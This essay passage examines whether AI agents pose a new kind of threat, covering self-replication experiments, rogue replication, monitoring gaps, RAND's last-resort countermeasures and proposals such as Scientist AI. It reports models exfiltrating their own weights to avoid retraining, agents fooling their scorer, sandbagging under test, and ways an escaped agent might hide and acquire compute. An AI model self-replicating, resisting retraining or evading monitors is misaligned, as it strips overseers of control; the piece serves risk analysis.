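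Copying a model means moving its weights (the numbers it learned in training) to another computer with suitable chips, along with the software that runs it. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested whether models could break into a computer and copy a model onto it. Each target had one planted weakness, and a run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests. Leaving out runs in which the model refused, Qwen3.6-27B, a small Chinese model that anyone can download, succeeded 33% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 4, which came out nine months earlier. The Claude models installed a Qwen model rather than copying themselves, because their own weights stay on Anthropic's servers.

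In a longer trial, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a computer in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. It broke into each one with no human help after the first instruction. But researchers had told the models to copy themselves, and Air and colleagues note that AISI, in results up to late 2025, had seen no model try this without being told to.

Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly". He also pointed out that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network after every break-in would be very easy to notice. Dubber and Lazar had already answered a similar objection by citing cases in which hackers took hundreds of gigabytes without being detected in time, including thefts from the health insurer Anthem and the phone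 company AT&T. Their answer is reasonable for badly monitored networks, but a spreading model would have to escape notice repeatedly, while a thief may have to do so only once. The model could still survive if defenders noticed some of the copies.

Air and colleagues accept that real targets would have more defences, and they think the main bottleneck would be finding exposed servers with suitable chips. Anthropic has studied whether cheap household devices could replace those servers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that Anthropic's researchers linked 15 Android TV boxes, costing about $55 each, and ran one model across them. The boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second, so a 1,000-token reply would take about 43 minutes.

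In a separate test, GLM-5.2, a very large open model, spread software to all eight simulated devices in four trials out of five. But GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on the devices. None of the models small enough to run on cheap devices could manage the whole process. According to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026), Anthropic projected that small models could do so by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate.

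### Speed

Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent each work at ten times human speed, day and night. In one day they do 1,000 × 10 × 24 = 240,000 hours of human work. A person who works 2,000 hours a year would need 120 years to do the same.

A government could hire 120 people to do this work in a year, but people could not finish it by tomorrow. If the copies kept going for a year, they would do the work of 43,800 full-time employees.

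The calculation assumes that the work divides neatly among the copies and that they never have to wait. Suppose a break-in takes a person 10 hours of thinking and 10 hours of waiting for a scan to finish or an employee to open an email. An agent that thinks ten times as fast still needs 11 hours. A thousand copies could attack a thousand companies in those 11 hours, but they couldn't necessarily break into one company sooner.

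Nintil lists speed as one of the main advantages an AI system could have over people, and points out that even a brilliant system would pose little threat if it took a year to decide on each move.

Speed matters most where people are slow to react. Air and colleagues report that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. According to a 2024 industry report, the median company took 10 days to detect an intrusion. If every copy made another copy each hour, one would become more than a million in 20 hours. Exposed computers with suitable chips would run out long before there were a million copies, but taking 10 days to respond would still be far too slow.

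Defenders can automate too. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a new OpenAI rule that when an alarm is raised about one of the company's own agents, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The fastest copies in Air and colleagues' experiment also took about 30 minutes. OpenAI eventually wants to shut down agents automatically in severe cases.

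### Coordination and shared motives

A criminal who wants help has to recruit people, who might refuse, demand more money or go to the police. Copies of an agent may not need recruiting, as when hundreds of OpenAI agents joined the July attack. In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, attributes this to their training. If he is right, developers could train this behavior out, but they may not want to, because agents that work well together are useful to customers.

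Coordination also has drawbacks for the attacker. Agents that message one another leave a record that defenders can read, and a trick that fools one copy will probably fool many of the others.

A more serious difference is that copies of an AI model can share a motive. If a company has 1,000 employees, each with an independent 1% chance of turning hostile, about ten of them will. The chance that none will is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 0.004%, so a sensible company plans for a few traitors and relies on the other 990 employees to notice them. If the staff were instead 1,000 copies of one model, and that model had a 1% chance of having a hostile disposition, there would be a 99% chance that no copy is hostile and a 1% chance that all 1,000 are.

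Suppose a company could have either 1,000 employees, each with an independent 1% chance of being hostile, or 1,000 copies of a model that has a 1% chance of being hostile. The average number of hostile workers is ten either way, and 99% of the time the company is better off with the copies because none of them are hostile. But its safeguards work much less well with copies. If a large payment needs two signatures, the chance that both signers are hostile is 1 in 10,000 for two given employees and 1 in 100 for two copies. If the model is hostile, nobody honest is left to raise the alarm unless the company has kept some people or different models to check the work.

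Real models are less uniform than this, because the same model can behave differently depending on its instructions and what has happened so far in its task. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials after researchers trained it on documents suggesting that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without those documents, the rate was 0.5%. So one piece of news could change the behavior of a large share of the copies at about the same time, but not all of them.

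People don't always decide independently either. Soldiers follow the same orders, and the Russian officers accused of creating NotPetya didn't each decide separately to attack Ukraine. But an order has to pass through people who can disobey or leak it, whereas copies of an AI agent that all acquired the same disposition in training can act on it without an order.

Uniformity can also help the people in charge, because they can learn something about every copy by testing one, and can correct a fault in all of them. An employer can't learn whether 999 members of staff are honest by interviewing another one. This advantage disappears if the model behaves well only when it recognises a test, and the work of Højmark and colleagues makes that a reasonable worry.

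Using AI to watch AI is also unreliable so far. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring for Claude Opus 4.6 on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitoring caught 8 attacks every time and never caught 20 others.

### Punishment

Rep. Ted Lieu's office notes in *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) that the July attack would have been a felony if a human had carried it out. Prison temporarily stops an offender from reoffending and may deter others. Deleting one copy of an agent does neither if other copies are still running and don't change their behaviour in response.

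Punishment already fails to deter many of the most dangerous human attackers, so this difference is easy to exaggerate. Arrest didn't stop Arion Kurtaj of Lapsus$, and American courts can't reach the state hackers accused over WannaCry and NotPetya. Courts can also punish the companies and people who run an agent, which gives those operators a reason to control it. That works only while the agent has an owner the authorities can identify.

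An agent with goals of its own would have something to lose, so threats might still influence it. If it needed computers to reach its goals, it would have a reason to avoid actions that would lead people to take those computers away. But the threat would be weak if the agent expected a copy elsewhere to carry on. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) leaves deterrence and persuasion out of his analysis but thinks they would probably be critical parts of any overall strategy.

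Developers can retrain an AI agent, which is a power courts don't have over people. But they can retrain only the copies they have access to.

### Food, sleep and allies

An AI agent can need much more hardware than a human attacker. Kurtaj needed little more than a smartphone to break into Rockstar, but no phone could run GLM-5.2, which takes up more than a terabyte. Dubber and Lazar stress that software agents need no fuel, munitions or maintenance crews, but the machines that run them do need power and maintenance.

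Smaller models are cheap to run. Air and colleagues put the rent for the single chip that ran Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour, or about $9,000 to $18,000 for a year of continuous use. That is less than most hackers would accept as a salary. But a model stops running if the rent on its chip goes unpaid, while a human hacker who runs out of money can get a job or move in with relatives.

Needing allies limits a human attacker more than needing food or sleep. Even a dictator needs soldiers, clerks and engineers, any of whom might refuse an order. If copies of one AI system could do all of these jobs, that check on power would disappear. Current agents are far from this, because people still run the power stations, repair the servers and make the chips. Vermeer's worst case assumes a system that can survive without human maintainers, which would require very capable robots as well as very capable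 software.

### Could people stop a system at large?

Police stop hackers by arresting them, and investigators can disable a botnet, a network of hijacked devices, by seizing the servers that control it. A conventional botnet has a human operator who can go to prison, even when it is as large as Kimwolf, which included more than 1.8 million Android devices according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*. An AI agent that carried its own weights from machine to machine might have no human operator, and Anthropic warns that there would be "no centralized point to shut off".

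In 2024, METR published an analysis of what it called rogue replication. According to Air and colleagues, it treated agents that acquire their own resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat. At the time this was mostly speculation about future models. In AISI's 2025 tests, the best models were good at obtaining computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto it and keep their access. The 2026 experiments showed that models can now copy themselves when the target is weak, but not that a model could survive for months while skilled people hunted for it.

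There is a fairly good argument that agents of roughly human ability could survive. They could divide into many small groups, each with its own accounts and security habits, so that investigators who found one group would learn little about the rest. Insurgents and criminal hackers organise this way, and governments have found them very hard to eliminate completely. Surviving would not by itself let the agents take over, however. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, allows that some self-copying systems might spread widely while still being far from able to cause large-scale harm.

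An agent might not need to hack anyone. Aguirre told Gulf News that an agent could approach a cloud computing company and arrange to run there, either paying for the service itself or using the account of a customer who didn't know it was there. Its developer would then be unable to switch it off. In the same article, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, blamed the Hugging Face attack on negligence. Both could be right, because a careless company could let out an agent that later became hard to find. In October, *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) still described full escape as hypothetical.

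Critics also doubt that an agent could operate unsupervised for long, because AI models can fail badly in unfamiliar conditions. Dubber and Lazar reply that computers communicate in precisely specified formats, which makes a network much easier to deal with than a battlefield. They add that WannaCry and NotPetya did their damage without adapting. Those worms show that a simple program can do great harm, but a large model is much more complicated and has many more ways to break down.

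### RAND's last resorts

Vermeer considered the extreme case of a rogue AI that had spread around the world and was about to cause a catastrophe. He looked at three responses that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice.

The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. He estimates that covering the contiguous United States with strong pulses would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The walls of a data centre might still protect the chips inside. The explosions would badly damage the power grid, and other nuclear states could mistake them for the start of a war.

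Shutting down the internet would make it harder for copies of an AI agent to spread and coordinate. One approach is to disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its central servers, and nine of them are based in the United States. But other computers temporarily store these addresses, and an agent could use them directly. Physically cutting the connections would be more thorough, but there are more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. A shutdown would also cut off the banks and emergency services that people would need in a crisis, and it would not remove any existing copies of the agent.

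Vermeer's other option is to fight the rogue system with specialised AI. One kind of program would spread and use up the computing power the rogue system needed, while another would find and delete copies of the rogue system. He thinks these are more likely to work than the alternatives, though still highly speculative. A program that hunts copies under strict human control might be too limited to win, but one with more freedom might go rogue itself.

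He concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable, so preventing the situation is essential. That conclusion is reasonable for his extreme case but applies less to a smaller escape. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which he expects to be better than a nuclear pulse when officials know where the system is. He also left out responses that governments could prepare together.

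Officials would first have to work out what was attacking them. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to establish who was responsible. Hugging Face had the same difficulty in July, when it could tell that an AI system had attacked it but not whose system it was.

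People could also limit the damage without finding every copy of an agent. Dubber and Lazar recommend dividing up the networks of power and water companies, keeping manual controls that work when the computers fail, and storing important records offline. These measures would also help against human attackers, so they are worth paying for even if no agent ever escapes.

### What the agent would still need

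The most capable agents currently depend on their developers' servers. To run elsewhere, an agent would have to steal its own weights, transfer a very large amount of data undetected, and find enough powerful chips to run on. A developer that detected the agent before then could cut off its access. Axios describes a Salesforce product that works similarly, by blocking the credentials an agent needs to do anything. Blocking credentials is useful against an agent inside a company's systems but doesn't affect a copy running elsewhere.

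Once it had escaped, an agent would need a steady supply of computing power. It could rent this with stolen or earned money, which leaves payment records, or take it from other people, who might notice their machines slowing down. Vermeer points out that defenders could use whole data centres while the agent relied on whatever scattered devices it could find. Developers would also keep training better models, so an escaped copy would fall behind unless it could improve itself. These weaknesses protect people only if defenders act quickly. *The Closing Window* warns that once someone has copied a model's weights, it is extremely difficult to verify that no further copies exist.

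### Which differences hold already?

AI agents already work around the clock, and anyone with enough money can run thousands of them. Copies of one model share much of their behaviour, good or bad, and no court can punish them. None of this requires superhuman ability. Self-copying is also partly possible today. Small open models can do it against weak targets when told to, but nobody has shown that a leading model could steal its own weights and keep itself running against determined opposition.

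Human-level agents might be able to hide in small numbers. But to grow despite a worldwide effort to stop them, they would have to keep acquiring money and chips faster than defenders with far more of both could cut them off, which would probably require superhuman ability. To do without human workers entirely, they would also need robots. The existing differences between agents and human attackers can make an attack larger, faster and harder to deter, but they don't by themselves prevent people from recovering.

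## Is a large enough gap in capability a new kind of threat by itself?

Suppose two intruders get into a company's network with the same stolen password. They want the same data and work at the same pace, and neither can copy itself. One is as good as the best human hackers, and the other is far better than any person at every kind of thinking. Any extra danger from the second must come from its greater ability.

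Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a wide enough gap would be decisive. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a chapter called "We'd Lose", and the book's online *Resources for Chapter 6* describe trying to counter, contain or keep up with superintelligent AI as "a dicey affair". According to a review in Lawfare, the book leaves open whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

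### Strategies that nobody foresees

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* starts from the comparison with other animals that Carlsmith found inconclusive. He names six "superpowers" that a machine with better general intelligence than ours might have: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, an ability counts as a superpower only if it exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. A hacking superpower would be new by that definition, since no human hacker has ever outclassed every defender at once, but it is less clear that anything could get so far ahead.

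*Strong uncontainability* gives Yudkowsky's explanation of why a wide gap in capability is different from a narrow one. If you asked someone from the tenth century how people in the twentieth might cool a house, she might suggest building it somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room. She wouldn't think of an air conditioner, and even an exact blueprint wouldn't persuade her that one would work, because it relies on a relation between pressure and temperature that she has never heard of. A slightly better opponent finds moves that you missed but would have recognised as good, while a much better one might use moves that look pointless to you even as you watch.

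The room for such moves depends on the setting. *Rich domain* calls a setting rich if it has too many irregular possibilities for us to search, and if its known rules don't let us rule out particular outcomes. Tic-tac-toe on paper is at the poor end of the scale, followed by chess and Go, with the human brain, the internet and the real world at the rich end. A perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy, but Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* adds that this holds only while the player is confined to the game. In its deliberately silly example, a machine that could get onto the internet might offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. OpenAI's agents did something similar in July when they worked on fooling their scorer.

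There are also reasons to think that a superintelligence could surprise us only within limits. We know chemistry well enough to be confident that no intelligence can turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reactions, an example that *Strong uncontainability* accepts. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that a superintelligence is very unlikely to overturn established physical laws, so its inventions may look familiar even if they are better than ours.

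The air conditioner example is good evidence that a large gap in knowledge makes unforeseeable strategies possible, but not that superior intelligence would produce such a gap by itself. It compares two civilisations whose people had much the same brains. Yudkowsky takes this to strengthen his case, because if people can get so far ahead of other people, a better mind could presumably get further. But a tenth-century genius wouldn't have invented the air conditioner, which took centuries of shared experiments and record-keeping.

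Conquests are hard to use as evidence for a similar reason. Small European forces overthrew much larger states in the Americas, but smallpox and other diseases from Europe had devastated many of the communities they attacked, so the victories may not have been due to better technology and strategy alone.

A defender also doesn't always need to foresee the attacker's method. A tenth-century jailer who knew nothing about refrigeration could still stop a modern engineer from building an air conditioner by locking her in an empty cell. He would only need to know that she couldn't build anything without materials. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore most worrying for defences that depend on recognising a dangerous plan, such as having a person approve each of an agent's actions.

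### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Kapoor and his co-author Arvind Narayanan focus on power because they think talk of intelligence distracts from what matters. They point out that people today have far more power than their distant ancestors did, with nearly the same biology, because of knowledge, tools and technology. In that sense, modern people are already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology.

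Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path to disaster into two steps. First, greater capability gives AI systems more power. Then that power leads to a loss of control. People who worry about superintelligence tend to regard the first step as unstoppable, so they try to give powerful systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power, using measures such as audits, monitoring and least privilege.

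Grace makes a similar argument by imagining Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean because he benefits from the work of millions of other people. Someone twice as clever as everyone else gets a larger share of the technology that everyone uses, not technology that is twice as good. Grace also points out that the Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, and that the arrival of the famously brilliant John von Neumann did not shorten it dramatically.

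Political power is even less closely tied to intelligence. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, observes that if intelligence meant the ability to achieve one's goals, Stalin would be the most intelligent person ever. Rulers are powerful because many people accept their authority and cooperate with them. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, although Britain gained greatly from having many people like him. Patel expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else through ordinary capitalism, and thinks this is a better model than a single AI system outthinking the world.

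These arguments give good reasons to doubt that a brilliant machine would automatically rule, but they don't show that it would stay weak. Grace expects AI systems to be better than people at absorbing humanity's written knowledge and at coordinating, so a superintelligence would start with much of what Bob has rather than in Alice's position. One of Patel's readers adds that a single AI system could combine a great physicist's understanding of technology with a successful politician's understanding of people. Human rulers, by contrast, have to hire physicists and may not understand what the physicists make possible.

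The larger problem is that access depends partly on ability. The two intruders at the start had the same password, but much of an intruder's skill is in turning a little access into a lot. In AISI's Zero Energy test, GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network from a starting position in which GPT-5.6 Sol made no progress. Capability can therefore turn into power quite directly on a computer network. It is harder to see how it would in a parliament or an army, where other people have to cooperate.

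### Do people with AI keep up?

Narayanan and Kapoor don't believe AI is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. They except a few tasks such as chess, in which a person working with a program can hardly do better than defer to it. They attribute these exceptions to speed, which they consider irrelevant to most real tasks. When a task does need superhuman speed, as controlling a nuclear reactor does, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep control of the rest.

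In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its main reply, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, AI Futures Project, compares its opponents' doubts about intelligence to a spoof paper from 2017. The spoof "proves" that no machine can be larger than a person, because size has no single definition and a person standing on a train is larger than the train. A jumbo jet is still larger than a person, even though some comparisons of size are hard. Similarly, Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, even though nobody can say whether he was cleverer than Einstein.

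This is a fair reply to the claim that superintelligence is meaningless, but it doesn't address the claim about people with AI. Defenders can't count a hostile system's abilities as their own, so they need other AI systems that are about as capable and that they can trust. If they have such systems, the gap between attacker and defender may be small, even if both are far ahead of unaided people. If all the most capable systems share the attacker's goals, people with AI are in much the same position as people without it.

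The two groups also disagree about which human enemies are the right comparison. The AI Futures Project borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides threats into the Mossad (Israel's foreign intelligence agency) and everyone else. A good password is probably enough against everyone else, but nothing will help against the Mossad. Ordinary cybersecurity assumes that you know who your friends are, that no enemy will spend a state's resources on you in particular, and that hackers can't overturn the legal order that protects you. A spy agency can't assume its own staff are loyal, so it also works to make sure they are. The group thinks defence against a superintelligence would have to work this way too, and that the best plan is to avoid giving such a powerful adversary a reason to want you dead.

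Mickens exaggerates for comic effect. State attacks sometimes fail, or succeed but achieve little that lasts. Iran, for example, went on enriching uranium after Stuxnet. The comparison is still useful because it separates losing a contest from losing the ability to recover. Iran lost to a more skilled attacker but was able to rebuild, partly because the attacker had not tried to take over the country.

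### How much of a head start makes up for skill?

The Elo system in chess measures gaps in ability by rating players so that the difference between two ratings predicts the result. A player who leads by *D* points has an expected score per game of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. A lead of 400 points gives about 91%, and a lead of 800 gives about 99%. Each further 400 points divides the weaker player's expected score by roughly ten. Grace puts the difference between the best and worst human players at about 2,000 points. With that gap, the weaker player could expect to score one point in about 100,000 games.

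A stronger player can even up the game by starting without one of her pieces. Suppose the missing piece costs her the equivalent of 800 points:

| Lead in Elo points | Expected score from an equal start | Expected score with the handicap |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 91% | 9% |
| 800 | 99% | 50% |
| 1,200 | 99.9% | 91% |
| 1,600 | 99.99% | 99% |

From an equal start, a player with an 800-point lead and one with a 1,600-point lead both nearly always win, so the two leads look almost the same. With the handicap, the first player is evenly matched with the opponent, while the second still wins nearly every time. Restricted access handicaps an AI system in a similar way. A system's success in July 2026 or in a laboratory test can therefore show that a restriction was too weak for that system, but a restriction that holds against today's systems might still fail against later ones.

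The table unrealistically treats a missing piece as a handicap of a fixed number of points. The size of the handicap depends on the opponent. A beginner who is a queen ahead may soon lose that advantage, while a grandmaster will almost always win. Versions of the chess engine Leela, trained to play with missing pieces, can beat strong club players in fast games even without a queen. Chess players regard such a position as theoretically lost, but the engine wins because its opponents make mistakes.

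OpenAI had a comparable advantage in July because it could have shut the agents down at any time, but it lost that advantage through its own mistakes. More skilled defenders might have kept it, but so might equally skilled defenders with a simpler task. In chess, a club player with a king and queen can beat anyone who has only a king, because the winning method is short enough to learn. A proof checker or a physically disconnected computer may give people a similarly simple task, as long as nobody changes the setup.

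### How far can numbers replace skill?

A weak attacker with many attempts can also do as well as a strong one. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 300 fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The weak attacker therefore succeeds at least once about 95% of the time, the same as an expert with a 95% chance of success on a single attempt. Criminals have always been able to try many targets and passwords, so this supports the view that superior skill only makes an existing threat more efficient.

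But the attempts are seldom independent. If 300 attackers all use the same program against the same flaw, and there is a 99% chance that the target has fixed it, either all of them fail or any of them can get in. Their combined chance is 1%, the same as for one attacker. If they instead have ten methods, each with an independent 1% chance of working, and use each one 30 times, their combined chance rises only to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. Adding attackers therefore helps little unless somebody can invent new attacks.

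Defenders can also notice failures. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure leads the defenders to find the attacker and shut her out with probability *q*. If she can keep trying until she is shut out, her chance of eventually getting in is *p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)). With *p* at 1% and *q* at 5%, that is 17%. An attacker who is better at both breaking in and hiding might reverse the two figures, raising her chance to 84%. So skill improves the odds on each attempt, allows more attempts before anyone notices, and makes the attempts more varied, while adding more unskilled attackers does none of these things.

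Adding more people does not help if each attempt has no chance of success. Grace describes a scale of mathematical problems on which several people can solve problems at level 9 but nobody can solve one at level 10. Adding more people who can only reach level 9 may not help. The first AI system to reach level 10 would be only slightly better than the best mathematician, but it could do something that all of human society could not. Grace allows for this case even though she generally doubts that individual intelligence brings great power. If defending a network against some attack were a level 10 problem, an AI system slightly better than the best human expert could defeat every human expert.

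It is uncertain how many problems are like this. People who can't solve a problem alone can often divide it into parts, share partial results and build tools, which is how people usually solve hard problems.

### Where extra ability stops helping

Some tasks leave no room for improvement, but that is reassuring only if an agent can't change the task. Nobody can beat a competent person at tic-tac-toe, and Grace adds that a fork is already about 95% as good as a fork can be. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* uses the example of the Kobayashi Maru, a simulated battle in *Star Trek* that cadets can't win however intelligent they are. Captain Kirk did win it, by secretly reprogramming the simulator.

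In slides for a talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes three kinds of limit on human ability. In chess the limit is computation, and machines can far exceed it. In writing the limit is intrinsic to the task. In medical research the limit is knowledge that nobody has yet and that more thinking can't supply. He believes most tasks are not like chess.

Prediction has clear limits in chaotic systems such as the weather. Suppose the errors in a forecast double every two days, and the forecast is useless once they have grown about a thousandfold. It will last about 20 days, because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. Halving the initial errors adds only two days, and measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast only to about 40. A superintelligence could get everything possible out of the existing measurements, but it couldn't reconstruct measurements that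 nobody had made. This limits long, elaborate plans more than it limits plans that adjust as they go, the way a sailor reaches harbour by correcting for gusts she couldn't predict.

Experiments are another bottleneck. Narayanan and Kapoor note that AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars took more than two decades because they have to learn on real roads, where mistakes are dangerous. Suppose, similarly, that a drug takes a year to design and six years to test. A system that designed drugs instantly would only reduce the total from seven years to six. But if nine out of ten drugs fail, a company testing them one at a time needs an average of ten attempts, or 70 years. A system that could also pick the right drug first would need six years. Greater ability can therefore reduce the number of slow experiments even if it can't make any of them faster.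 The AI Futures Project similarly replies that learning to drive can't be inherently slow, since some teenagers are passable after ten or twenty hours.

These delays give less protection against attackers than against competitors. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out in a May 2026 essay on government intervention that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology before using it to cause harm. A hacker can test an attack thousands of times on her own copy of a program without involving regulators or patients. Someone trying to make a new pathogen would still need a laboratory, but might not care whether the experiments were safe.

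### Have the ceilings moved?

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. They thought people already performed close to the limit set by chance.

The AI Futures Project agrees that a limit exists but sees no reason to put it at the human level. It points out that forecasting has improved since 1980, when professional pundits might have seemed the best possible forecasters. Researchers have since identified "superforecasters" who do better, and found ways to combine their predictions that do better still. The group compares treating the current record as the limit to seeing that the fastest person can run at 25 miles an hour and concluding that this is also the speed of light. MIRI, the research institute that Soares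 runs, gives a biological reason to doubt that the limit is at the human level. The width of the birth canal restricted the size of human brains, but a company can give an AI system ten times as much computing power by connecting ten times as many chips.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they never meant a fixed biological limit. They expect people to keep improving as they get better data and tools, including AI. They claim that enormous amounts of computation don't improve forecasting as they do chess, so a trained team with fairly simple tools can forecast nearly as well as anything could.

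Results so far count against these predictions but don't settle the question. By 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that language models forecast better than the median member of the public, and it projected that they would match superforecasters by mid-2027. Matching superforecasters would make it less plausible that AI can't meaningfully outperform teams of them, but wouldn't disprove it. A 2025 experiment found that GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than people in most one-to-one debates. But people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate, so the result is weak evidence about whether an AI system could persuade a guard to open a door.

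Mathematics has changed more. AI systems have solved problems that had defeated people for years, and in 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, the study of arrangements of points and shapes. These problems are at or near Grace's level 10. In hacking, the Astra models have already surpassed AISI's forecast. In both fields, a system can try ideas quickly and check them with little effort, so progress could still be slower in medicine or politics. These results are much harder to reconcile with the idea that AI will, in general, stop at the level of the best people.

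Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves repeatedly. Even then, they expect external obstacles to limit the systems' power, since an AI system can't remove a legal restriction or a shortage of data by improving its own design.

### Are corporations already superintelligent?

A corporation can outperform any individual at a wide range of tasks, and it pursues profit, which is not the same as what humanity wants. *Why Not Just Think of AGI Like a Corporation?*, a talk by Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compares the two on these grounds. If superhuman ability were dangerous in itself, large companies might already have destroyed us. Grace rewrote the standard argument for AI catastrophe with "corporation" in place of "AI system" and found that nearly all of it still made sense.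 Corporations cause real problems, but few people expect them to end human control of the future, so she concludes that the argument must be missing a step that explains the difference.

Corporations may differ from a superintelligence in the kind of ability they have. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* uses Bostrom's distinction between superintelligence that comes from speed, from many minds working together, and from better thinking. Corporations come closest to the second kind. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* adds that they are superhuman only at work that divides well among many people. A company can build an airliner, which no individual could, but on a problem that a single mind has to hold all at once, it is no better than its best employee and may be worse. The record of corporations is therefore reassuring about systems that do a great deal of ordinary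 thinking, but it is much weaker evidence about a system that could solve level 10 problems.

The more common reply is that corporations are made of people. A board that wanted to poison the world's water would need chemists, drivers and accountants, who would be poisoned too. Any of them could refuse or call the police, and the directors could go to prison. A company's goals can diverge somewhat from human interests, but not as far as the goals of a system with no people in it.

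This reply is persuasive, but accepting it means giving up the claim that ability is dangerous by itself. If it is right, corporations are fairly safe despite their abilities because they are made up of people, and a superintelligence would be more dangerous mainly because it might not need people. A superintelligence that still depended on human workers would face some of the same restraint, although the workers might not know what they were helping with.

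A company's human staff are also less of a safeguard for people outside it. The East India Company conquered much of India with its own army and governed it until the British government took over in 1858. Its human directors, shareholders and soldiers did not prevent the conquest, even though most of the soldiers were Indian.

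## What are the alternatives to building it?

People who object to building an agentic superintelligence usually propose an alternative. Bengio wants AI systems that are very intelligent but have no goals. Aguirre wants governments to stop anyone from building superhuman general-purpose systems, at least until people know how to control them. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society better at withstanding attacks and accidents. How attractive each proposal looks depends a good deal on whether the threat is of a new kind.

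### A predictor without goals

Bengio calls his proposal Scientist AI, and LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit he helps lead, is trying to build it. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), he compares today's language models to actors, because developers train them to imitate people and then to please them. He would rather train something like a psychologist, who tries to work out why people say what they say.

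The design that Bengio and colleagues published in 2025 has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data and estimates how likely each one is to be true. An inference machine then uses these theories to estimate the probability that a particular answer to a question is correct. If the programmer at the online shop asked how likely a new checkout page was to charge some customers twice, the system might answer "4%", and it would have no goal that depended on whether she published the page.

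Bengio and colleagues think dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and ways to act on the world. Their proposed Scientist AI would have as much intelligence as possible, no goals and very few ways to act. Bengio hopes to train a system that never wants to escape, whereas Armstrong and O'Rorke assumed that their oracle wanted to escape and looked for ways to confine it.

One of the two unusual features of Scientist AI's training is contextualisation, which separates what people said from what is true. A job candidate who tells her interviewer "I agree with you" may be lying to get the job. A language model trained on her words learns to say the sort of thing candidates say, including the lies. Scientist AI's training data would instead record that she said she agreed, which is certainly true, and the system would have to estimate whether she meant it.

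The other feature is consequence invariance, meaning that training never rewards the system for what happens after people read its answers. Scientist AI would train on a fixed dataset, so, like the counterfactual oracle, it could not raise its score by influencing anyone. It would also start afresh with each question, so it could not carry a plan from one answer to the next.

Bengio and colleagues add that training would favour simple theories, which makes hidden goals less likely. Each extra bit of information needed to describe a theory halves its starting probability, so a hidden agenda that took ten bits to describe would make a theory 1,024 times less likely at the start. This protection is weak, because a large body of data can easily outweigh that factor if the more complicated theory predicts better. The researchers expect that such a theory usually wouldn't, but they say the question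 needs more research.

### Blocking an agent's actions

A system that only answers questions can restrain an agent if the agent needs the system's approval to act. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Before the patch is installed, the system estimates the likely benefits and harms and how uncertain they are.

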